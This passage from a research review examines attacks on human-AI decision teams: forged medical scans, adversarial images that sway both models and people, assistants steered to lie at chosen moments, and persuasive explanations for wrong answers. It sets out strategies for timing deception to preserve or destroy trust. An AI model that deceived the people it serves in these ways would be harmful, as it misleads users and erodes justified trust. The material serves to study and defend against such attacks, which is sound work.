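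The quality of the forgery strongly affected detection. Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, in which a program pasted ready-made tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten forgeries but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had visible borders.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a generator to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones, then tested the altered images on a diagnostic model they had built. The alterations changed the model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and inserting it in 209 of 319. Before the images were altered, the model had recognised only 44 of the 74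 real cancers in the test, and a better model might have resisted more of the attacks.

Five breast-imaging radiologists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The two who took the most time were among the less accurate overall.

Seniority did little to help experts spot fakes in any of these studies. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between years of experience and accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked for an AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a skin condition, among real ones, and trainees found it more often than senior doctors. That experiment used only one fake, so the result could easily be due to a quirk of that picture.

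The type of image generator made a much larger difference in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025). The 32 gastroenterologists in that study recognised every fake from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, but only 22.7% of those from a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. Trainees and senior doctors scored about the same.

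### What a warning changes

Tordjman and colleagues' results cannot show how much a warning helps, because they measured different things before and after it. Before the warning, 41% of the radiologists noticed fakes, and after it, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly.

Mirsky and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect by telling the same three radiologists about the attack after the first trial, then asking them to find the added and removed cancers in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones, probably because a suspicious reader can examine a nodule closely, while a removed nodule leaves nothing to draw attention to the spot.

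The warning may not have helped with removed cancers at all. In the first trial, the radiologists missed them in 81 of 90 readings, so the miss rate was already 90%, and it is unclear how Mirsky and colleagues arrived at 95.8%. The second trial used only five scans of each kind and addressed a different question from the first, so the drop to 70% is encouraging but imprecise.

Warned readers also start to doubt genuine images. The radiologists in the second CT trial raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their decisions, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that doctors this unsure would often fail to report an attack. Before showing five radiologists any fakes, Zhou and colleagues gave them 100 genuine mammograms and asked whether each was real, fake or uncertain. Three of the five marked at least 40 of them as fake or uncertain. Heuer described the same danger in intelligence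 services that expect deception and dismiss genuine reports.

Training had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered mammograms, each with a third image that highlighted the differences, and then tested them on new ones. These averages come from the five radiologists' published scores:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes identified | 46% | 49% |
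| Real images recognised | 83% | 78% |
| All images classified correctly | 64% | 64% |

The averages don't show how much individual radiologists' results changed. One went from identifying 35% of the fakes to 51%, while the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. The radiologists mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, but nobody had explained to them how the fakes differed from the real images, so a proper course might work better.

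Direct comparison helped more. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed among those built on real X-rays, each next to a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84.4% for the Google model. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the radiologists knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake. In a hospital they wouldn't know that, and they couldn't be sure any comparison image was genuine unless the hospital kept reliable records of where its images came from.

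The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. If only 1 in 1,000 X-rays were forged, the same performance would produce about 170 false alarms for every forgery caught. Because 80% of the images in the study were fake, the radiologists would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary work, but they might also catch fewer forgeries.

### Detecting a fake and reaching a diagnosis

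Radiologists can diagnose an image accurately and still be poor at telling whether it is real. In the first phase of Tordjman and colleagues' study, diagnostic accuracy was about 92% for both real and fake X-rays, according to JUCM. For a fake, a "correct" diagnosis means naming the condition the image was supposed to show. An insurance fraudster who submits a fake X-ray of a fracture wants the radiologist to diagnose that fracture, so high diagnostic accuracy on fakes helps the fraudster.

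The gap was even wider in *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* (2024), which used synthetic X-rays of a shinbone fracture associated with child abuse. Three radiologists diagnosed the images accurately but correctly labeled only 45% to 58% of them as real or synthetic, about the same as guessing.

Experiments that test only whether readers can tell real images from fakes, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, do not measure wrong diagnoses. Wang and colleagues even told the readers which disease each X-ray was supposed to show. A radiologist who misses a forgery might still treat the patient correctly if earlier scans, symptoms or a blood test contradict it. Zhou and colleagues point out that doctors normally have such information, and that it would quickly expose an image of a different person. This information would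 be less useful for detecting a small change to the patient's own scan.

Detecting a forged image does not reveal what the original showed. A radiologist who suspects that someone has erased part of a scan still doesn't know whether there was a tumour there, and has to order another scan. An intelligence analyst who rejects a doctored satellite image may be unable to get a new image of the same scene, particularly if vehicles there have moved.

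CT-GAN gives the best evidence of harm to the decision itself, because the radiologists in its first trial made diagnoses without knowing about the attack. They agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. More experienced radiologists rated the fake cancers as more dangerous.

### Small changes that affect both people and machines

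The medical forgeries changed what the image showed. An ordinary adversarial example leaves the subject recognisable, so a human check should catch the machine's error. Several experiments with everyday photographs tested whether adversarial changes also influence people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten vision models would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye, because details that the eye cannot see would have no effect on people. 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further processing. As a control, some photographs had the same alteration turned upside down, which damaged the image about as much but no longer fooled the models.

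Participants made more mistakes with the adversarial photographs than with the control. In another test, they had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a photograph of an aeroplane. They chose the answer that the alteration favoured at a rate above chance, so the alteration pushed them towards a particular answer as well as making the picture harder to see.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different category, and asked, for example, which version of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. Even with the smallest alteration, which changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people were slightly more likely to choose the version that the models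 rated as more cat-like.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects, using models trained to resist adversarial examples. Fooling such a model takes a more meaningful change to the image, and people respond to that change too. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

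| Study | Viewing time | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above the control | 57–89% of attacks succeeded on models not used to make them |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Unlimited | 52% chose the version the attack favoured (chance is 50%) | 85.3% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, largest change in the main test | 200 ms | About 90% no longer named the original animal; 60% named the one the attacker chose (chance is about 11%) | Similar disruption with roughly half the change |

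The range for Elsayed and colleagues' human effect comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who reanalysed the same experiment. Neither study suggests that subtle noise would make an analyst with time to look mistake a truck for a tank. Elsayed and colleagues report that their images generally did not fool people who could look without a time limit, and Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made few errors when they only had to name what was in a picture. A shift of two percentage points could matter to someone who shows an image to millions of people, but it would hardly help someone who needs to deceive one particular analyst.

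Gaziv and colleagues' result is more worrying for human-machine teams. Standard models make strange mistakes that people easily overrule. Training a model to resist attacks would make it fail less often, but if it also makes the remaining mistakes more like human ones, the attacks that still fool the model may be the ones most likely to fool the analyst too. The participants may not have been wrong, though, because an alteration that makes most people see a bird in a photograph of a dog may have drawn a bird. This makes no difference to a deceiver as long as the viewer believes the photograph is unaltered.

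Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found less overlap between human and machine errors. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they examined earlier claims that people can guess how a machine will label an adversarial image. Participants were often making educated guesses from colour or other superficial features, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement between people and the machine fell almost to chance.

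Attack-resistant models do not classify images exactly as people do either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) tested 17 of them on images designed to make other models disagree. The models matched individual participants' answers 67.3% of the time, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The overlap between a machine's weaknesses and an analyst's therefore depends on the model and the type of attack, and it has to be measured for each system.

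### Separate scores and joint decisions

The main medical experiments tested people and machines separately. A radiologist with AI support would see a diagnostic model's reading of an altered scan before deciding, but no radiologist in these experiments did. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the altered mammograms fooled the AI 69.1% of the time, and individual radiologists missed between 29% and 71% of the fakes. These rates are hard to combine because the radiologists' images came partly from a different set than the AI's. If the rates held for the same images and the two failed independently, 20% to 49% of the fakes would get past both.

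Working together could make the results worse, through automation bias, or better, because a correct mark from the AI makes the radiologist look again. The separate scores don't show which happens more often.

A second check by the AI could have helped little with the CT scans. The AI misread all 30 scans with added cancers, so it could not have corrected a radiologist on any of them. Among the 30 scans with cancer removed, it still found cancer in four. Even a radiologist who accepted every correct AI finding and ignored every wrong one would have avoided at most four errors with its help.

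## Experiments in which the AI's advice is attacked

In two experiments, participants received advice from an AI, some of it deliberately wrong, before they made a final decision. This is closer to how a human-machine team works than most of the imaging experiments, in which nobody saw the machine's answer before judging the picture. One of the two tested attacks that make people stop using an accurate system, and the other tested an assistant that misleads people while trying to keep their trust.

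### Obvious errors and the loss of trust

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online piecework site, to sort photographs of birds into nine types, such as sparrows and gulls. For each photograph, participants guessed the type, saw an image classifier's answer, and then gave a final answer. The classifier was 96% accurate when it was not under attack.

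Each participant judged 26 photographs. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 by changing the pixels so that the classifier gave a wrong answer. They left the last ten alone, and the classifier got all of those right. The last ten showed how much participants still relied on the classifier's correct answers after seeing it fail.

The attacks targeted randomly chosen photographs for some participants, and photographs that most people find easy for others. To identify the easy ones, Lu and colleagues had 179 people identify birds without any AI. If nearly everyone gave the same answer for a photograph, the researchers assumed that people felt sure about it. They then trained a second model to predict this from the photograph alone, and it was right 87% of the time. An attacker with such a model would not need to survey people about every new photograph.

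The final results came from 225 participants. Those who had seen the classifier fail on easy photographs followed it less often on the last ten photographs than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). The classifier was right on all ten, so participants were wrong whenever they rejected its answer. The effect on participants' reported trust was marginally significant (p = 0.07).

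This is likely because none of the three steps revealed the correct answer, so participants could recognise an error only from their own knowledge. Someone who sees an obvious gull labelled "sparrow" knows that the classifier is wrong, but may assume that its label for an unfamiliar bird is correct.

Lu and colleagues also varied how wrong the answer was. In some attacks the classifier named a random type of bird, and in others the type it rated least similar to the one in the photograph. This made no clear difference. They suspect that birds the classifier rates as very different may still look alike to people.

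The evidence for the effect of timing is modest. Timing accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how often people followed the classifier. Lu and colleagues tested three main outcomes, and the p-value of 0.031 would not pass the stricter threshold of about 0.017 often used for three tests. The difference was not significant for the third outcome, which was how often participants switched to the classifier's answer after first disagreeing with it. Switching measures the AI's influence more directly because it excludes cases where people had already chosen the same answer, but it is noisier because it uses fewer decisions. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment compares two ways of attacking and does not show how much either reduced trust compared with no attack.

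### Estimating trust from decisions

An attacker cannot ask the target how much they trust the AI, but may be able to see whether they accept its answers. Lu and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to estimate trust from those decisions. The model assumes that the person is always in one of a few trust states, which nobody can observe directly. Each new task may move the person into a different state, with a probability that depends on whether the task is easy for people and whether the attacker has corrupted the AI's answer. The state affects how likely the person is to accept that answer. An algorithm finds the probabilities that best fit a record of past decisions.

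Suppose a trusting person accepts 90% of the AI's answers and a distrustful one accepts 40% (both figures are invented), and the attacker at first considers both states equally likely. If the person rejects an answer, the probability that they are distrustful rises from 50% to about 86%. The attacker repeats this calculation after each decision the person makes.

The attacker also has to decide whether another attack is worthwhile. Lu and colleagues gave a simulated attacker half a point whenever the person rejected the AI's answer and subtracted a penalty for each attack, to represent effort and the risk of exposure. Before each task, the program compared the expected total score with and without an attack, looking two tasks ahead. When the penalty was small, it did about as well as attacking every task, and when the penalty was very large, it did about as well as never attacking. With a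 moderate penalty, it did better than all the simpler strategies, including attacking every easy task.

This second stage used only simulated people. In the main test, they followed a hidden Markov model that Lu and colleagues had fitted to their bird experiment, and the attacker used the same type of model to predict them. Real people might be harder to predict. The method also did well against an invented population that was half sceptics and half enthusiasts, but those people never changed their habits.

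### An assistant that chooses when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, the attacker wanted people to keep listening to the AI assistant. Twenty-five teams of three university students met in person to answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with the assistant. In each round, the players picked a difficulty level and answered individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score.

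The team scored the points that its players had given to members with the right answer:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of points that player i gave to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if member j was right and 0 if not. Suppose each player has 100 points and the three players give the assistant 40, 30 and 20. The team scores 90 out of 300 if only the assistant is right, and 210 if only the assistant is wrong. The players never had to agree on one answer, so the score measures how well they judged whom to believe rather than whether a joint decision was correct.

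For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and made no attacks. In each of the remaining 15, a program chose whether the assistant should give a true or false answer. To give a false answer, the assistant repeated the answer of the most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong, so the false answer had that player's support. In its planning, the program assumed that the assistant would be right whenever all three players were right, so the assistant never contradicted a team that was unanimously correct.

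To plan ahead, the program needed a model of how the players would distribute their points after each success or failure. The researchers compared two models. One was a small neural network, trained on earlier games, that used each member's results over the last five rounds. The other was a psychological model based on the Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

### Trust as a Beta distribution

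Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed the Beta model for one person working with one machine. The version in *Learning to Lie* is:

trust ~ Beta(1 + wₛnₛ, 1 + w_f n_f)

mean trust = (1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f)

The person has seen nₛ successes and n_f failures. The weights wₛ and w_f determine how strongly the person reacts to each success and failure, respectively. With no experience, mean trust is 0.5.

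Suppose a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 2. After nine successes and one failure, mean trust is 10/13, or 0.77. One more failure lowers it to 10/15, or 0.67, and the assistant would then need seven successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.77. Each failure lowers trust less when the record is long. After 90 successes and ten failures, another failure lowers mean trust only from 0.81 to 0.80, so an attacker facing people whose trust changes this way would benefit from waiting until the assistant has a long record.

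Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model's predictions had an average error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than two earlier models had. The model did not suit some participants whose trust swung up and down unpredictably, or four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

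The model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that people learn immediately whether it succeeded. An attack breaks the first assumption, because the assistant's early successes no longer indicate how accurate it will be. The model still weights old and recent results equally, so it predicts a gradual loss of trust even if a real person would react to a sudden run of errors.

*Learning to Lie* extended the model to teams by calculating each player's trust in every member, including themselves, and scaling the results to add up to 1. The extended model also let players react differently to humans and to the AI. In the original version of the paper, this model predicted how players divided their points less accurately than an assumption of equal shares. The neural network's predictions were the most accurate.

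An early version of *Learning to Lie* appeared at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For the main conference in 2026, the researchers changed the subtitle and revised the abstract to say that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" the neural network. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, the conference version replaced the random Beta draw with a simpler formula, which did predict the players' points better than equal shares. The tests of the attacks gave the same results as before.

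### How much the attacks hurt

Thirteen teams faced the assistant that used the neural network, and 12 faced the one that used the Beta model. Average scores fell in both groups once the attacks began, by 24% and 15% respectively according to Papernotes. The fall was statistically significant for the neural network (p below 0.01) but not for the Beta model (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two attackers was significant (p below 0.05). Given that result and only 12 teams, it is unclear whether the Beta attack did any harm.

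Players grew suspicious during the neural network's attack and gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but they did not learn to give more to their best player or fewer to their worst. *Learning to Lie* concludes that people came to distrust the assistant only after it had done considerable damage. Players also gave the assistant more points on hard questions than on easy ones, so it had more influence on the questions where they were less able to check its answers.

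The falls are measured from each team's first ten rounds to its attacked rounds. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so boredom or harder questions could explain a fall, but the published figures make this unlikely. They cover 375 questions, equivalent to all 25 rounds for 15 of the 25 teams. Hard questions made up 47% of the first ten rounds and 49% of the rest, and average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%.

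A bigger problem is that when the assistant began giving false answers, the teams also lost its good advice. Suppose players are right 42% of the time, give a third of their points to an assistant that is right 75% of the time, and divide the rest evenly among themselves. They earn about 53% of the available points. If the assistant stops answering and they divide all the points among themselves, they earn 42%, a fall of about 21%. That is similar to the falls in the experiment, even though no one has misled the players. This doesn't prove that the deception had no effect, because real teams didn't divide their points so mechanically. A comparison group whose assistant went silent after round ten would have shown how much of the damage came from the false answers.

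The attacker also had the unusual advantage of knowing the correct answer and each player's own answer before it chose what to say. The paper argues that needing such accurate information makes the attack largely ineffective in the real world. In a military deception, an adversary knows where its own missile launchers are, but it would rarely know what each analyst privately thinks.

### Language models in the same game

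The researchers also replayed the games with language models in place of the humans who divided the points. They withheld the trivia questions because the answers might have been in the models' training data. They gave the models a record of who had been right in earlier rounds, what each member had answered and what the players had written in the chat. The replay was a fair test of the same attack because the attacker's choices depended only on who had been right, not on how the points were divided.

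Overall, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, while GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. The attack significantly reduced the scores of all four models. Scores fell most for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, partly because these two had scored higher than the others before the attack.

The models failed despite a warning that the humans did not receive. Their instructions said that one or more teammates might be malicious and that they should identify such teammates and give them no points. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The chat logs improved GPT-4o-mini's score considerably, while a longer history of results added little, apparently because the players' conversations contained clues about who was right that the record of wins and losses did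 not. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) later used the game's data to test whether language models can detect the attacker.

### Two aims that require opposite timing

An attacker who wants to destroy trust, as the one in Lu and colleagues' study does, should cause errors that people are certain to notice. The attacker in *Learning to Lie* loses trust with each false answer, so it should give false answers only when people are unsure or already disagree.

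An adversary who wants analysts to ignore a missile detector could make it label a bus as a launcher. One who wants them to believe in a false launcher would do better to use a blurred image that they cannot judge for themselves. Defenders who watch only for obvious mistakes would notice the mislabeled bus but might miss the false launcher in the blurred image.

Both experiments only partly address the question of when to attack. Lu and colleagues varied which tasks they attacked, but not whether the attacks came early or late. In *Learning to Lie*, every team had ten normal rounds first, so we can't tell how much the good record helped the attacker. Neither experiment tested the finding from Fan and colleagues' simulation that a few well-timed attacks can do more harm than frequent ones.

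### Good records and feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurate the AI was. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

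The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. The first two rows come from experiments with 123 and 128 students, in which the fifth question was one they felt unsure about and the AI's answer was right about half the time. The other rows come from an experiment with 420 students. There the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI's answer was always false. In the last two rows, the AI stated its answer without any conversation.

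| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct, answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Confident and correct, answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

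Without feedback, students followed an AI that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times, and the difference was not significant. In the experiment on unsure answers, the students without feedback did rate the consistently wrong AI as less accurate than the consistently right one, but they followed it just as often. Here too, a questionnaire about trust would have given a misleading picture of reliance.

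Feedback protected students against an AI that was always wrong, but not against one that had first been right. When the AI contradicted a correct answer they were sure of, 67% of the students who had seen it confirmed as right four times gave up their answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Feedback during the honest rounds may therefore help an attacker like the one in *Learning to Lie*. Once the false answers begin, feedback works against the attacker, which is presumably why the trivia players eventually gave the assistant fewer points.

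An attacker may not need to build trust first. In a fourth experiment, all the participants were online workers who received feedback. On the first question, a language model changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four right answers the figure was 90%, not a significant increase. A comparison that adjusted for how often the model argued for the truth found a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust and lose it when they see errors.

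Participants were also poor at recognising sabotage. In the first experiment, those whose AI was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, even though the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. An analyst who is similarly unsure might report a software fault and never start a security investigation.

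*Learning to Lie* may understate the danger to intelligence analysts, because its players learned the right answer within minutes and could correct their opinion of the assistant. Analysts seldom get such prompt feedback. Lu and colleagues' attack on trust would probably be harder to carry out against analysts who can judge few cases with certainty.

### Evidence from professionals

Crowd workers on a base payment of $1.20 and students playing trivia have little to lose from a wrong answer. Professional analysts know their subject better and would have to defend their judgement, so they may check the AI's advice more. Neither Lu and colleagues' experiment nor *Learning to Lie* appears to have been replicated with professionals.

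The closest evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

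| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Much as in *Learning to Lie*, the advice was reliable at first and then false, and it misled radiologists doing their own job. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. The researchers had also fixed the wrong suggestions in advance, so the result does not show how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing mammograms that radiologists find hard to judge.

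Other medical studies also found that wrong AI advice does harm, though they did not test an attack. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI recommendations than they had without any. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases, but biased answers removed much of that benefit. Specialists gained nothing even from good lists. An attacker could therefore most easily deprive the less experienced doctors of the AI's help.

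## Experiments in which a wrong answer is explained persuasively

An analyst who cannot check an answer directly will often judge it by the reasons given for it. For example, if software labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, with the explanation that its length and axle spacing match a known type, the analyst may not know whether the label is right but can consider whether the explanation makes sense.

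An attacker who controls the explanation may not need to change the answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) lists several ways to change only the explanation, such as altering the template a language model follows to justify its answers, or rewriting the text before it is displayed. In the paper's scenario, the model makes mistakes on its own, and the attacker adds a convincing justification to each one.

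### Trust in wrong answers

Fan and colleagues, who also built the simulation of attack timing, recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant worked through 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and business. Each question came with an answer, presented as the AI's, and an explanation from the language model Llama 3.3. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

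One sample question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI wrongly answers "upward movement of the epiglottis". The epiglottis folds down to cover the airway. The AI's explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid, reassures the reader that biology can feel overwhelming, and cites a well-known physiology textbook.

The explanations varied in four ways:

- **Reasoning:** seven forms, including analogies, step-by-step arguments and a plain statement of the answer.
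- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations, or no outside evidence.
- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- **Format:** plain text, or text with visual emphasis such as bullet points and emoji.

Together these make 126 possible framings. To measure an attack's success, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a framing s:

ΔT(q, s) = mean trust under attack − mean trust in the benign case

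People who could reliably tell wrong answers from right ones would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means participants trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more. The table groups the results by the reason participants chose. The last row combines the published averages and includes a few ratings with other reasons.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, correct answers | Gap |
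|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.37 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the difference between wrong and correct answers is not significant. That row leaves out many of the people most likely to have spotted an error, because someone who knows an answer is wrong will tend to give their own knowledge as the reason. Across all ratings, participants trusted the wrong answers somewhat less than the correct ones, but their average rating for wrong answers was still above the midpoint of the scale. The same was true of participants who relied on their own knowledge, a group that probably included some who recognised the errors and others who were sure of a wrong answer.

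Some framings produced large positive gaps. The largest, 0.91, came from step-by-step reasoning with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication.

The ranking of individual framings is not very reliable, though. Equations appeared only in mathematics and logic questions, yet the 42 framings with equations take five of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten. Even if every mathematics and logic question had used one of them, each framing would have averaged only about 20 ratings for wrong answers and four for correct ones. Averages of so few ratings vary widely by chance, and the highest of the 126 averages could easily be positive even if all the framings worked equally well.

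### Difficulty, subject and expertise

The effects of difficulty and subject rest on many more ratings. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question.

| Questions | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium difficulty | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High difficulty | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
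| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

Participants clearly trusted the wrong answers less than the correct ones on easy questions, but more on hard questions and on those in medicine and business. Ignorance alone would not explain the greater trust in wrong answers, because people who have no idea of the answer should trust both about equally. Persuasion is one possible cause. Another is that test writers design wrong options to attract people with partial knowledge. Anyone who vaguely remembers that the epiglottis protects the airway might choose the wrong answer to the swallowing question even without reading an explanation for it.

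Education had a less obvious effect. The gap was −0.26 among people who had finished only high school and −0.19 among those with some college or an associate degree. It ranged from −0.51 to −0.59 among people with a bachelor's degree or higher. Fan and colleagues interpret the larger gap as greater resistance to attack, but all the education groups trusted wrong answers about equally, with averages between 4.34 and 4.54. People with at least a bachelor's degree had a larger gap mostly because they trusted correct answers more.

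Familiarity with AI is even harder to assess. People who said they were not at all familiar with it gave only 38 ratings, about as many as one participant would. Younger people distinguished less between wrong and correct answers than older people did, but only five participants were 65 or over. These traits differ from professional expertise in the subject of the question, which the experiment did not test.

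Although three-quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. Participants apparently never learned the correct answers. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also kept following a consistently wrong AI when they received no feedback.

### Persuasion or failure to spot the error

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people often failed to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones when both came with fluent explanations. We can't tell from this experiment how much the explanations contributed, because nobody saw a wrong answer without one.

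The plainest framing, a bare statement of the answer with no outside evidence, a neutral tone and plain text, might serve as a substitute. If participants trusted wrong answers more with elaborate framings than with this one, persuasion would probably be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues instead compare the options within each of the four categories. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers with no outside evidence in nearly every subject, but in most subjects they trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy. In medicine and engineering, the form of reasoning made little difference.

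Even the plain framing is not a neutral control, because the instructions told the language model to persuade users that the given answer was correct, and the researchers discarded the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness. They also define the benign case first as an explanation without any framing and later as a correct answer with the same kind of framing, so it is unclear which comparison produced the gaps for individual framings.

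Participants also never had to accept or reject an answer. They only rated their trust, and they had nothing to lose from being wrong. A rating of 4.5 therefore does not show how many people would have acted on the answer.

An earlier experiment does include the missing comparison. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label calling the statement true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

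For news headlines, a deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The explanation therefore accounted for about 30% of the total effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison may exaggerate deception's advantage, because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when the AI agrees that it's false. Even people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Explanations for false headlines were less effective when the conclusion didn't follow from the reason given.

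Participants in the other half of the experiment rated trivia. One of the published examples has its labels swapped, so the correct explanation, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, is marked as deceptive. The results for headlines do not depend on that item.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to accept or reject an AI's answers and paid them for judging correctly, whereas Danry and colleagues measured beliefs. Participants were high-school graduates, and the answers were to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table is based on the published rates, and its last column is approximate.

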